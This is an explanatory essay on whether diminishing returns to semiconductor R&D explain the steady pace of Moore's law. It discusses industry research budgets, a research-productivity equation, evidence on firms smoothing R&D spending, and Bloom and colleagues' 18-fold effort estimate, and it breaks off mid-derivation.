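# Diminishing returns to chip research and the steadiness of computer hardware progress

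## What hardware progress is, and how chip research is paid for

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, the electrical switches it uses to calculate and to store data. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he revised this to every two years, and chipmakers have kept roughly to that pace since. This trend, known as Moore's law, is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor.

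In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that chip density had grown about 35% a year for nearly half a century. They also found that doubling density took more than 18 times as many researchers when they wrote as it had in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the yearly percentage improvement divided by research effort, fell by about 6.8% a year.

If more researchers bring faster progress, an eighteen-fold increase should have bent the line upward. If instead the problems get harder as chips improve, it seems a strange coincidence that total research grew at just the rate that kept the line straight, since no single body set that total. Any explanation depends on what counts as progress and as research, and neither is as simple as the chart makes it look.

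### Density, performance and price

Transistor density is the number of transistors in a given area of silicon. Performance is the number of operations a chip carries out per second. Price-performance is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, which is the figure that matters when deciding how much computing to pay for.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "3 nm" or "2 nm", and the leading edge is the most advanced node in volume production. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production of its 2 nm node at the end of 2025 and has scheduled its next full node, A14, for 2028. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015), engineers in the 1980s named each node after a generation of memory chip, and from the early 1990s they named it after the shrinking features of the transistor. The numbers in the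 names kept falling after they had stopped matching any particular length on the chip.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a company moves a chip from a 3 nm process to a 2 nm process and keeps its area the same. If the process names were literal lengths, the new chip would have (3/2)² = 2.25 times as many transistors. Suppose it actually has 1.5 times as many, performs only 1.3 times as many operations per second because of heat, and costs 1.4 times as much. Density has risen by 50% and performance by 30%, but price-performance has fallen by about 7%, since 1.3 / 1.4 ≈ 0.93.

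For decades the measures moved more or less together because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, a scaling rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The rule broke down in the early 2000s, when transistors shrank below about 100 nanometres. Current began to leak through transistors that were supposed to be off, and engineers could no longer make large cuts in the voltage. After that, according to Chris Mack, the lithography specialist who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, engineers shrank transistors mostly to make them cheaper.

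Even that benefit was declining. Mack estimated in 2015 that over the previous decade the cost of finished silicon per unit area had risen by about 10% a year, while the area of each transistor had shrunk by about 25% a year. At those rates, transistor density grew by a third each year, but the number of transistors per dollar grew by only about a fifth.

Price-performance also depends on factors outside the factory: better designs and thinner profit margins both raise it. NVIDIA (2026), the largest designer of AI chips, reported a gross margin of 75% for the quarter to July 2026, so the direct cost of its products was a quarter of what customers paid. If competition pushed that margin down to 50% with costs unchanged, prices would halve and price-performance would double without any technical advance. The puzzle that Bloom and colleagues describe concerns density, and a result about density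 does not automatically apply to price-performance, which is the measure needed to forecast how cheap computing will become.

### Who does the research, and who pays

Several kinds of organisation do chip research. Designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm decide what a chip should do and how to lay out its circuits, but own no chip factories. Foundries manufacture other companies' designs. TSMC, which pioneered that business, says it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Its research goes into manufacturing processes that all those customers can use. Intel and Samsung both design and manufacture chips. Toolmakers supply the factories with equipment. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Universities and public or shared laboratories, such as imec in Belgium, Leti in France and ITRI in Taiwan, also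 do chip research.

Companies pay for nearly all of the research and development (R&D) that semiconductor manufacturers do. In 2021, these manufacturers performed $47.4 billion of R&D in the United States, and companies paid for $45.5 billion of it, according to NCSES, the federal agency that surveys research spending.

The chip industry's two large outlays are R&D and capital spending. R&D pays people to find out how to make a better chip, while capital spending buys the buildings and machines that make chips in quantity. US-headquartered firms spent $70.0 billion on R&D and $49.5 billion on capital in 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025). The mix varies widely between firms. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia spent $7.05 billion on R&D and $2.7 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets. Samsung spent more on capital than on R&D in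 2025, 52.2 trillion won against 37.7 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung tops global chipmakers with nearly $59.2 bil. in investment* (2026).

Sales pay for both research and capital spending, through a chain of purchases. The buyer of an AI server pays Nvidia, which spends part of the money on its own research and part on having TSMC make the chips. TSMC spends some of what it receives on research and much more on machines. The companies that make those machines use some of the revenue to fund their own research. Part of a chipmaker's capital spending therefore pays for its suppliers' R&D.

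Worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment came to $135.1 billion in 2025, according to SEMI (2026), the equipment makers' trade association. The Semiconductor Industry Association puts toolmakers' R&D at 11.4% of their sales in the United States. If that share held worldwide, toolmakers would have spent about $15 billion on research. Standard totals often leave this spending out. For example, the market researcher IC Insights, whose figures Semiconductor Digest published in 2020, counted designers, foundries and integrated manufacturers but excluded toolmakers, materials suppliers, universities and public laboratories. A measure of research effort based on such totals will miss any shift of work from chipmakers to their suppliers.

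### Current budgets

US-headquartered chip firms spent a record $76.8 billion on R&D in 2025, or 18% of their $425 billion in sales (LaRocca 2026, *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*). The share was 22% the year before. It fell because sales rose by a third while R&D spending rose by about a tenth.

In 2024, the most recent year counted, the world's 20 largest chip companies spent nearly $99 billion on R&D, 17% more than in 2023, according to TechInsights data reported by TechSpot. IC Insights found that R&D averaged 14.6% of worldwide chip sales from 1978 to 2019.

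Individual firms' budgets appear in company accounts, in the stock-exchange filings that the market researcher TrendForce cites, and in a ranking of ten chip companies that Asia Business Daily's *Spent More in Crisis* describes. The figures for TSMC come from its *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025.

| Company | Main role | R&D, latest full year | R&D as a share of revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
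| Samsung | Designs and makes chips; also makes phones and appliances | 37.7 trillion won (about $25 billion) | 11.3% | Asia Business Daily |
| Nvidia | Designs chips | $18.5 billion | 7.3% (quarter to July 2026) | TrendForce; NVIDIA |
| Intel | Designs and makes chips | $13.8 billion | 26.1% | TrendForce; Asia Business Daily |
| TSMC | Makes other firms' designs | NT$246.4 billion (about $7.9 billion) | 6.5% | TSMC |

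Samsung's place at the top is misleading, because its figure covers the whole company. TechInsights put Samsung's spending on chip research alone at $9.5 billion in 2024, compared with Intel's $16.55 billion. TSMC leads in manufacturing but spends less on research than Intel, both in dollars and as a share of revenue. However, Intel's budget also covers designing its own processors, while TSMC's customers pay for their own chip design, so the comparison is weak evidence of which firm gets more from each researcher.

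Research budgets do not follow sales closely from year to year. Nvidia's R&D rose by 64% in the year to July 2026, while its revenue rose by 106%. In bad years, research spending is steadier than sales. Worldwide chip sales dropped by 12% in 2019, and the share of sales spent on R&D rose from 13.0% to 14.6%, which implies that research spending hardly changed. The Semiconductor Industry Association describes the same pattern in the slump of 2001 and 2002, when sales plunged and R&D held up much better. Samsung even raised its combined research and factory spending from 78.0 trillion won in 2022 to 88.9 trillion won in 2023, when its operating profit fell to about 6.6 trillion won, according to Asia Business Daily.

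This steadiness makes the puzzle harder to solve. The industry seldom cuts research sharply, so industry-wide totals are weak evidence of what a sharp cut would do. Individual firms provide better evidence because their budgets vary more.

### Rock's law

Moore also passed on a less famous rule, Rock's law, which he credited to Intel board member Arthur Rock. It holds that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. An advanced factory now costs more than $10 billion, according to the blog Conversable Economist, which summarised a 2025 study of the industry's economics by Brian Albrecht and co-authors.

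Doubling every four years is growth of about 19% a year. Worldwide chip sales grew much more slowly, at 6.8% a year from 2001 to 2024, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Over 20 years at those rates, the price of a factory would rise 32-fold and the industry's sales less than fourfold. Each new factory therefore costs a larger share of the industry's revenue, and fewer companies can sell enough chips to justify one. This helped split the industry into designers and foundries, since a foundry can fill an expensive plant with orders from many customers.

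Transistors could still get cheaper while factories got more expensive, because the more expensive factories produced far more. Mack noted that lithography machines in 2015 cost 100 times as much as they had 35 years earlier but also patterned silicon wafers 100 times as fast.

Rock's law concerns capital spending, but the cost of research has also risen. About 20 years ago the analyst Dan Hutcheson warned that chip R&D was growing by 12% a year and chip sales by only 6%, and that research and engineering would take up 40% of sales by 2020. The R&D share in 2019 was only 14.6%. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– The R&D Crisis redux*, credits collaboration and consolidation for the lower share, and fears that the problem has returned now that so few leading-edge manufacturers remain to merge.

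When two firms merge research programmes aimed at the same problem, the industry spends less on R&D but may learn just as much, so spending can be a misleading measure of research.

### The research equation

Economists who study such questions often use an equation that goes back to Charles Jones in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets it out in nearly this form, with a different letter for effort:

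**yearly growth of A = θ × A^(−β) × S^λ**

A is the level of the technology, for example transistor density or price-performance. S is research effort, which equals R&D spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, or roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Over long periods, rising wages can make effort grow noticeably more slowly than spending. US chip firms' R&D spending grew by about 7.5% a year from 2001 to 2024, but if skilled wages rose by, say, 3% a year, effort grew by only about 4.4% a year. Theta (θ) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

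Lambda (λ) measures short-run returns, or how strongly progress in a given year responds to that year's effort. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the year's growth. With λ = 0.5, it multiplies growth by 1.41, and with λ = 0.2, by only 1.15. λ is likely to be below 1 because researchers in a crowded field duplicate one another's work, and some experiments cannot start until others have finished, however many researchers are available.

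Beta (β) measures rising difficulty, which is how fast research productivity falls as the technology improves. With β = 0.2 and constant effort, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 13%, so five doublings cut it in half. The leaking transistors of the early 2000s are an example of rising difficulty, since engineers met that problem only because they had already made transistors so small.

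The two kinds of diminishing returns are easy to confuse because both mean that more money buys less progress than one might hope. A low λ makes research less productive when a lot is spent at once, so spreading the same effort over more years avoids the loss. Spreading out the effort does not avoid rising difficulty, which depends on how far the technology has advanced, regardless of how long that took.

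In the simplest case, where λ is 1 and β is 0, a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues took this as their starting hypothesis, but the chip record contradicts it. When β is above zero, growth stays constant only if effort grows at β/λ times the growth rate of A. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while effort grew by somewhat under 7%, so β/λ is about one fifth.

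We can learn only that ratio from the long straight line. A world with λ = 1 and β = 0.2 would have produced the same line as a world with λ = 0.2 and β = 0.04, given the same smooth rise in research. The two worlds would differ only when research departed from its trend. If the industry halved its research for a year, growth of 35% would fall to 17.5% in the first world and to about 30% in the second. This is why interruptions and surges in funding are such important evidence.

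For simplicity, the equation treats a year's research as if it produced results within that year, but TSMC is already developing a node that it will not manufacture in volume until 2028. A cut in research could therefore take several years to affect the products on sale.

There are three competing explanations for the straight line. The first is that steady budgets keep progress steady. It assumes that λ is far below 1, so that ups and downs in spending matter little but a year of skipped research is expensive to make up. The second, which emphasizes β, is that steady progress needs ever-growing budgets, so the line stayed straight because research effort kept growing and will bend when that growth stops. The third is that research spending does not set the pace, and that progress instead follows the passage of time, the experience gained from making more chips, or a shared industry expectation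 that Mack called a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

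## The view that steady budgets keep progress steady

Steady progress during an 18-fold rise in chip research looks like a strange coincidence only if progress responds strongly to effort. With λ = 1, progress could have stayed steady only if the problems became 18 times harder. With λ = 0.14, 18 times as many researchers would have sped up progress by a factor of only 18^0.14, or about 1.5, and a modest rise in difficulty would have cancelled that.

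Chipmakers also would not need to coordinate to keep progress steady. At that value of λ, a year with 10% more effort than usual brings little more than 1% more progress, so firms only have to keep spending roughly what they usually spend, as they did even in the slump of 2019.

### Why extra researchers add less than their share

One reason is duplicated work. Suppose a team of engineers has a 30% chance of solving some manufacturing problem within a year. With two independent teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% (1 − 0.7²), and with four it is 76%. Going from one team to two multiplies the chance of success by 1.7, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.77. Going from two to four multiplies it by only 1.49, for a λ of about 0.58. In this example λ falls as the field becomes more crowded, whereas in the research equation it is fixed.

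Scarce talent has a similar effect. If chip firms raise their budgets by 50% and this pushes up specialists' pay by 20%, they can hire only 25% more specialists. Standard measures of effort can miss this. In their estimates for the whole US economy, for example, Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Those average earnings barely change when only chip engineers become scarce. The data would then show a large rise in effort but little extra progress, just as they would if λ were low.

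Some steps also have to happen in order. If a test wafer takes ten weeks to pass through a factory, a team that must see one result before planning the next test can run about five rounds a year, however many engineers it employs. The team can start later stages before earlier ones have finished, but it risks having to redo work if an early result is not what it expected.

In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, the business scholars Dierickx and Cool (1989) called this general problem "time compression diseconomies", meaning the extra cost of building something up quickly instead of slowly. They argued that companies cannot simply copy a successful rival because some assets, such as a reputation or a capable research department, are not for sale. A company has to build them through years of consistent spending, and spending more only partly makes up for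 having less time. They suggested that MBA students may not learn as much in a one-year programme as in a two-year one, even if the school doubles everything except the time.

Dierickx and Cool gave a precise version of the claim for research. Spending at a given rate for a whole period adds more know-how than spending at twice that rate for half the period, even though the total spent is the same. In the research equation, this is equivalent to λ being below 1. Doubling the effort for half the time produces 2^λ / 2 as much progress as steady work, which is 84% with λ = 0.75, 66% with λ = 0.4 and 55% with λ = 0.14.

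The paper is theoretical and contains no data of its own. It cites studies from 1967 and 1968 by the economists F. M. Scherer and Edwin Mansfield as evidence that crash research programmes do worse than slower ones. Later writers have sometimes relied on the paper more than this justifies. For example, *Proactive R&D Management and Information Disclosure*, an article about chemical companies, cites it as research showing that lasting competitive advantage requires steady R&D.

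A later entry on the idea in the *Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management* emphasises cycle times and limits on how fast an organisation can absorb new resources. These limits matter for a research group that doubles in a year, because its experienced members have to spend much of that year teaching the newcomers.

Half or more of R&D spending pays highly educated scientists and engineers, according to *The Financing of Research and Development* (Hall, 2002). Much of their knowledge is tacit, or unwritten, so a firm that loses its research teams loses that knowledge too. If it cuts research for a year and then restores the budget, it has to rebuild some of the expertise it already had. It may also have helped a competitor, because dismissed specialists take valuable knowledge to their next employer.

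Duplicated work, scarce talent and steps that must come in order are forms of crowding, which makes research less productive when the level of effort is high. Disruption, such as the loss of teams, harms research when that level changes. A firm that permanently doubles its research department goes through the disruption once, but any crowding lowers its output per researcher every year.

### What a skipped year costs

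The research equation can quantify crowding. Progress is easiest to count in units of what the usual budget achieves in a year, which for chip density is roughly a 35% improvement. If rising difficulty is set aside for now, a budget *b* times the usual size produces b^λ units.

If a firm does no research for one year and wants to make up the loss in the next, it needs two units of progress that year. So b^λ must equal 2, and the budget must be 2^(1/λ) times normal. With λ = 0.4, that is 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times the normal budget.

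Spreading the recovery over five years is cheaper. The firm must then fit six years' progress into five, or 1.2 units a year, which requires a budget of 1.2^(1/λ) times normal. With λ = 0.4, that is 1.58 times normal. The extra 0.58 a year adds up to 2.9 normal annual budgets over the five years.

The table gives the results for four values of λ and the effect of a small cut. The values 0.4 and 0.14 are estimates that appear again with the hardware forecasts.

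| λ | Budget needed to make up a skipped year in the next year (normal = 1) | Extra annual budgets needed if recovery takes five years | Progress lost in a year when the budget is 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 8.5% |
| 0.14 | 141 | 13.4 | 3% |

The firm saved one annual budget by skipping the year, so the net cost of the five-year recovery is one budget less than the table shows. The net cost is zero with λ = 1, about 0.4 budgets with λ = 0.75, 1.9 with λ = 0.4 and 12.4 with λ = 0.14.

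Catching up more slowly reduces the firm's extra spending, but never below 1/λ annual budgets. This is because, near the normal budget, spending 1% more buys only λ% more progress. The limit is 2.5 annual budgets with λ = 0.4 and about 7 with λ = 0.14.

The last column comes from the same curve. With a budget 20% below normal, the year's progress is 0.8^λ units, or 0.97 if λ is 0.14. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on a chart of transistor density. When λ is low, the curve is steep near zero and almost flat around the usual level of spending. Anyone who believes for this reason that modest cuts do little harm should also believe that a complete stop is very expensive to make up for.

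The figure of 141 is best read as meaning that a one-year recovery would be impossible. For US-headquartered chip firms, 141 times the 2025 R&D budget would be about $10.8 trillion, and no industry could raise that much or find enough engineers to spend it on.

A λ of 0.14 might also be badly wrong for budgets close to zero, even if it describes ordinary variations in budgets reasonably well. If λ were 0.14 at every level of spending, an industry that cut its research by 99% would still make 52% of its normal progress, which is hard to believe.

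If the firm keeps 1% of its research going during the bad year, the formula gives a budget of 16 times normal for a one-year recovery, instead of 141 times. The exact cost of a skipped year therefore depends on the part of the curve for which ordinary budgets provide the least evidence.

### How firms treat their research budgets

If cutting research and rebuilding it later is expensive, firms should try hard to keep their research budgets steady, and there is a good deal of evidence that they do.

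Bloom (2007), in *Uncertainty and the Dynamics of R&D*, compared American manufacturing firms' behaviour in one year with their behaviour two years earlier, using data from 1990 to 1999. The correlation was 0.69 for rates of R&D spending, 0.27 for investment in physical capital and 0.08 for sales growth. So a firm's rate of R&D spending was fairly predictable from its rate two years earlier, while past sales growth barely helped predict later sales growth.

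Firms also treat temporary and lasting changes in cash flow differently. Himmelberg and Petersen (1991), in *R&D and Internal Finance*, studied 179 small American firms in high-tech industries from 1983 to 1987. When a firm's cash flow rose or fell from one year to the next, its R&D responded less than half as strongly as its spending on buildings and equipment. Using a method designed to isolate lasting changes, they found that a 10% rise in cash flow went with about 6.7% more R&D and 8.2% more physical investment. Managers seem to have been willing to change their research budgets, but tried to avoid doing so when they expected a change in cash flow to be temporary.

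Firms can use cash reserves to keep their research budgets steady. Petersen (2011), in *Cash holdings and R&D smoothing*, examined the boom and bust in share issues from 1998 to 2002, when young firms found it first easy and then very hard to raise money. By building up cash and then drawing it down, these firms reduced the swings in their R&D by about 75%. Firms with easier access to finance also kept their R&D steady, and needed less cash to do so.

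The pattern was similar in the financial crisis of 2008. Brown and Petersen (2015), in *Which investments do firms protect?*, found that firms that did research typically cut physical investment far more severely than R&D. The firms used their cash to protect research but not physical investment, and some seem to have let their stock of buildings and machines shrink so that research could continue.

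Firms' use of cash to smooth R&D can mislead researchers who look only for a link between cash flow and R&D. In *Do financing constraints matter for R&D?*, Brown, Martinsson and Petersen (2012) studied a large sample of European firms. They at first found little sign that a lack of finance held research back, but they found strong evidence of this once they allowed for the smoothing.

None of this measures the adjustment cost that firms are trying to avoid. Himmelberg and Petersen cite estimates by the economists Jeffrey Bernstein and Ishaq Nadiri for four industries. In all four, the marginal cost of adjusting R&D was higher than that of adjusting physical capital, and in chemicals and machinery it was two to several times as high. But Bloom wrote in 2007 that there were still no structural estimates of the cost of adjusting R&D, meaning estimates derived from a full model of firms' decisions.

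Large cash reserves don't prove that the cost of adjusting R&D is high, either. In *R&D Dynamics and Corporate Cash*, Gao and Zhao (2017) modeled an industry with several possible reasons for holding cash and found that this cost had a relatively small effect on how much cash innovative firms held. Difficulty in raising money, competition, and knowledge leaking to other firms all mattered more. Firms might hold cash for those reasons and also use some of it to keep research steady.

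Some firms do cut R&D, and the cuts may fall where they take longest to notice. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2024), in *Research and/or Development?*, used US Census data to study companies that had to refinance during the 2008 crisis. These companies cut R&D substantially, mostly in basic and applied research. They largely spared development, the work of turning known results into products. The effect appeared three years later in their patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them. An R&D total can therefore look fairly steady while the research behind future products shrinks.

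Smoothing is also weaker evidence for a low λ than it first appears. A firm with λ = 0.14 that cuts research by 20% one year has to spend about 24% more than normal the next year to make up the lost progress. After subtracting the 20% it saved, the net cost is about 4% of one year's budget. With λ = 0.4 it is about 3%. It is not obvious why a young company would hold large reserves to avoid such a small loss.

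Disruption explains the behaviour better. A 20% cut may mean dismissing a fifth of the researchers, and the firm cannot get the same people back a year later. If that is why firms keep budgets steady, though, we cannot conclude that small cuts do little harm. A cut that delays equipment purchases might do almost no harm, while an equally large one that breaks up a team could set a project back by years.

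*R&D Spending*, an analysis of 3,711 listed companies between 1982 and 2003, provides some direct evidence on this. It compared firms that kept research budgets nearly constant with firms that let them rise and fall with opportunities. The firms with more variable budgets produced fewer and worse patents. All the harm came from unpredictable changes in spending, while predictable changes had either no effect or a good one. The paper warns managers who cut R&D to meet quarterly profit targets that restoring or even increasing it later may not undo the damage.

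That finding supports the claim that interruptions are harmful, but it points to disruption as the cause much more than crowding. A surge in effort leads to duplicated work whether or not anyone saw it coming, so if crowding were the main problem, predictable swings should have done harm as well. A firm that plans ahead can limit the disruption by recruiting gradually and keeping its key people. The finding may also have other explanations, since companies with erratic research budgets are often badly run or in trouble. The statistical method uses firms' own earlier behaviour to reduce that problem, but it cannot rule it out.

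### What it costs to hurry

Crowding should be easier to see inside individual projects. If managers decide to finish a project in half the time, with the same amount of progress required, the work has to go twice as fast. That takes 2^(1/λ) times the yearly budget for half as many years. With λ = 1, the total cost does not change. It rises by about 26% with λ = 0.75, nearly triples with λ = 0.4 and becomes about 71 times as large with λ = 0.14. Finishing 1% sooner raises the cost by about (1/λ − 1)%, which is 1.5% with λ = 0.4 and about 6% with λ = 0.14. A study that measures how a project's cost depends on its duration can therefore be used to estimate λ.

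In the classic work of this kind, *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process* (1971), Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues asked how far a company could shorten the time to market by spending more, and noted that economists then had almost no information on the question. They presented a time-cost curve for each of 29 product innovations. In a companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971), they examined what made cost more or less sensitive to time and how far companies had carried out different stages in parallel. They also compared the time each project took with the time that would have maximized expected profit.

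This is about as close as anyone could get to the right experiment, since no company develops the same product twice at different speeds. But the comparison with the most profitable timing depended on managers' estimates, including guesses about schedules they had not followed. A manager who had just finished a difficult project might well exaggerate how much it would have cost to go faster.

More recent evidence from the oil and gas industry suggests the opposite. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) studied 459 investment projects around the world between 1997 and 2010. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. Going faster would have reduced the cost of about 88% of the projects, and only 12% showed the time compression diseconomies that Dierickx and Cool described.

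This is only indirect evidence about research, because building an oil or gas facility mostly means applying known methods. A slow project also keeps running up monthly costs for offices, managers and rented equipment, which the research equation leaves out. Still, the result raises the possibility that many projects are running well below the most efficient pace and could speed up for a while at no extra cost, even if exceeding that pace is expensive. An industry that had become slow or complacent could then respond strongly to pressure or new money, at least at first.

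Learning by experience seems to behave more as Dierickx and Cool expected. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) studied fertility clinics in the United Kingdom. Clinics that gained experience faster had lower success rates, so they learned less from a given amount of practice. The effect was larger for clinics that mainly treated complex cases. If chip engineering resembles the complex cases, this mildly supports the view that λ is low, but a clinic's success rate is a very different measure from transistor density.

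Project costs also give a reason to doubt that λ could be as low as 0.14 inside a single firm. At that value, a company could stretch a five-year project to six years and cut its total cost by about two thirds. Most finance directors would accept the delay unless it meant losing the market. With λ = 0.4, the saving would be about a quarter, which seems more like a choice real companies might find difficult.

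A very low λ is easier to believe for an industry than for a single project. When two chipmakers solve the same problem separately, the industry pays twice for one advance, but neither firm sees any waste in its own accounts. Each might find extra researchers well worth hiring, even though the industry gets little additional progress from their combined spending. Time-cost studies of individual projects leave out this duplication between firms, so they could find a fairly high λ for each project even if the λ behind Moore's law is much lower.

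### How much of a gap closes unaided

With λ = 1, delaying research does not make it more expensive. A firm that skips a year and spends double the next buys the same amount of research as one that spends steadily, and it makes the same progress over the two years, though its customers wait longer for better chips.

If the industry skipped a year and then returned to the research budgets it had planned, part of the gap would close even without extra spending. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip research effort grew by about 6.8% a year.

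1. The technology is now one year behind. Researchers face last year's problems with this year's budget.
2. Last year's problems were about 6.8% easier relative to the budget, so the researchers make about 1.07 years' worth of progress in one year.
3. The gap shrinks from one year to about 0.93 years.
4. The following year the advantage is slightly smaller, because the technology is less far behind. Again the industry closes about 6.8% of whatever gap remains.
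5. After ten years, the remaining gap is 0.932^10, or about 0.49 of a year.

Half of the gap has therefore closed in about ten years without any special effort. With λ = 1, the level of the technology depends only on the total research ever done on it. The missing year is a fixed amount of research, so its share of the total shrinks as the total grows by 6.8% a year.

The recovery is much slower if λ is low. The problems then need to get only λ × 6.8% harder each year to keep the line straight, so being a year behind gives a smaller advantage. With λ = 0.4, the industry closes about 2.7% of the gap each year and takes about 25 years to close half of it. With λ = 0.14, it takes more than 70 years. A low λ also makes the gap costly to close through extra spending.

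All of this assumes that the industry resumes work with the knowledge it had when it stopped. *Supply, demand, and technological progress*, an essay for readers of the online forum LessWrong, defends this assumption. Knowledge is easy to store and hard to destroy, so weak demand may stall progress but does not reverse it. Even a bankrupt company will probably sell its technology to a competitor. The essay adds that bubbles can have lasting benefits, as when the technology boom around 2000 paid for research that made semiconductors permanently cheaper.

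The argument is convincing for patents, designs and machines, but less so for the tacit knowledge that Hall describes. A firm can store the instructions for a manufacturing process and still have nobody left who knows why an engineer chose a particular temperature.

Dierickx and Cool compare a firm's know-how to water in a leaking bathtub, with R&D flowing in from the tap. By itself, the leak makes a skipped year of research less harmful in the long run. Suppose know-how loses 15% of its value each year, the rate Bloom used in his model, and a firm normally spends just enough to hold it at 100. After a year without research, its know-how is 85. If the firm then returns to its normal budget, the level rises to 87.25 the next year, because a smaller stock leaks less. Half of the gap closes in a little over four years. This recovery assumes that the normal budget still buys the normal amount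 of know-how, which is doubtful when the people who used to spend it have left.

For a single company, the position of its competitors matters too. Surveys that Hall cites found that imitating an invention could cost 50 to 75% as much as developing it, so a chipmaker that has fallen behind can save some money by learning from what has worked for others. But Dierickx and Cool point out that firms with a large stock of know-how are often better placed to add to it, so a leader may pull further ahead while the laggard is still rebuilding. If the whole industry skips a year, no company is ahead for the others to imitate.

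## The view that steady progress needs ever-growing budgets

If λ is low, most of the researchers whom chipmakers added after 1971 made little difference. The rival view is that they contributed their full share, and that chipmakers needed them all because the problems kept getting harder. The main evidence for this view is the 18-fold rise in chip research that Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (*American Economic Review*, 2020).

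### Where the 18-fold figure comes from

Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors on a processor doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, rather than measuring progress year by year. They treated this as a constant growth rate of 35% a year, continuously compounded, which is a rise of 41% from one year to the next. They argued that any slowing of Moore's law towards the end would only strengthen their result, because more research would then have produced less progress.

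To measure research, they started with the R&D spending of 30 chip firms and 11 toolmakers from around the world. Some of these firms, such as IBM, RCA and Toshiba, also made many other products, so the economists used US patents to estimate how much of their R&D went into semiconductors. If a fifth of a conglomerate's patents were for semiconductors, they counted roughly a fifth of its R&D.

They then divided spending by the wages of skilled workers to get research effort. Pay rises faster than consumer prices in a growing economy, so dividing by prices would have made research seem to become less productive even if the same number of people had kept up the same pace. Laboratories also buy equipment and materials, but the economists showed that wages are still the right divisor in standard growth models. The results were similar when they used GDP per person instead.

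"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which means that research productivity halved about every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts in 2014 would have been doubling about every 40 days.

Because the economists assume constant progress, their estimate of research productivity falls by the same factor that research effort rises. The accuracy of this estimate therefore depends on how well they measured effort, which depends heavily on which firms they counted.

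### Which firms belong in the total

The 2017 working paper gives several alternatives to the main estimate. In the "narrow" versions, the economists adjusted every firm's R&D by its share of semiconductor patents. In the "broad" version, they made this adjustment only for conglomerates and counted all the R&D of specialised chip firms. Some versions also give half weight to conglomerates and to newer firms that mainly make memory chips or chips for cars and televisions.

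| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, some firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Broad, some firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% |

The Intel figures are the least useful because Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's estimated research. Its 347-fold increase mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a giant. This is a reason for caution about *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on the blog Soft Machines that uses Intel-only figures to chart the rising cost of doubling processing power.

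The estimated growth in research effort depends heavily on how much of the older firms' work is counted. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues put the rise at 78-fold, with alternatives from 25-fold to 1,382-fold. They had not yet used patents to include the chip research of large conglomerates. Intel's share of the 1971 total was 2.7% in that draft and 0.4% in the later version, so the new data must have made the 1971 total several times larger, which reduced the estimated growth. If the later version still misses some early research, the true rise was smaller than its estimate of 18-fold.

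In the published article, Bloom and colleagues added a check that does not assume constant progress. They replaced the 35% with measured growth in the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour, capital and other inputs combined. By this measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 5 to 13 between 1975 and 2011, depending on which R&D they counted. That fall is smaller than in the main estimate but still large.

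On his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón examined the underlying data in 2020 and doubted that all these companies belonged together. Broadcom and Analog Devices spent heavily on research, but he questioned whether either had ever made a chip that appeared on a Moore's law chart. Intel was by far the largest spender, so its problems alone might have lowered the whole industry's figures.

Ricón had some evidence for this. Intel's R&D spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold. Yet between 2016 and 2020, AMD's scores on a standard speed test improved about sixfold and Intel's by only half. The comparison favors AMD because AMD has TSMC make its chips and may have learned from Intel's work. It still suggests that Intel itself caused some of the fall in research productivity.

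Ricón then left out the chip designers and counted only TSMC and the toolmakers, whose work most directly involves fitting more transistors into a given area. Their research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. He concluded that no plausible choice of firms would yield constant research productivity.

The eightfold rise he found took place over 20 years, while the narrow estimate covers 43, so the two match less well than he thought. Effort in his sample grew by about 10.5% a year, more than twice as fast as in the narrow estimate. Part of this growth probably reflects research moving between companies, because TSMC was still small in 1995 and later took over manufacturing for many other firms. His check supports the claim that effort rose a great deal, but it is a poor guide to how fast.

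### Chips have a low β

Combined with these growth rates, the research equation gives an estimate of how much harder research is getting. With λ = 1, the equation is yearly growth of A = θ × A^(−β) × S.

1. For growth to stay constant, A^(−β) × S must stay constant.
2. When A grows, A^(−β) shrinks at a rate of β times the growth of A.
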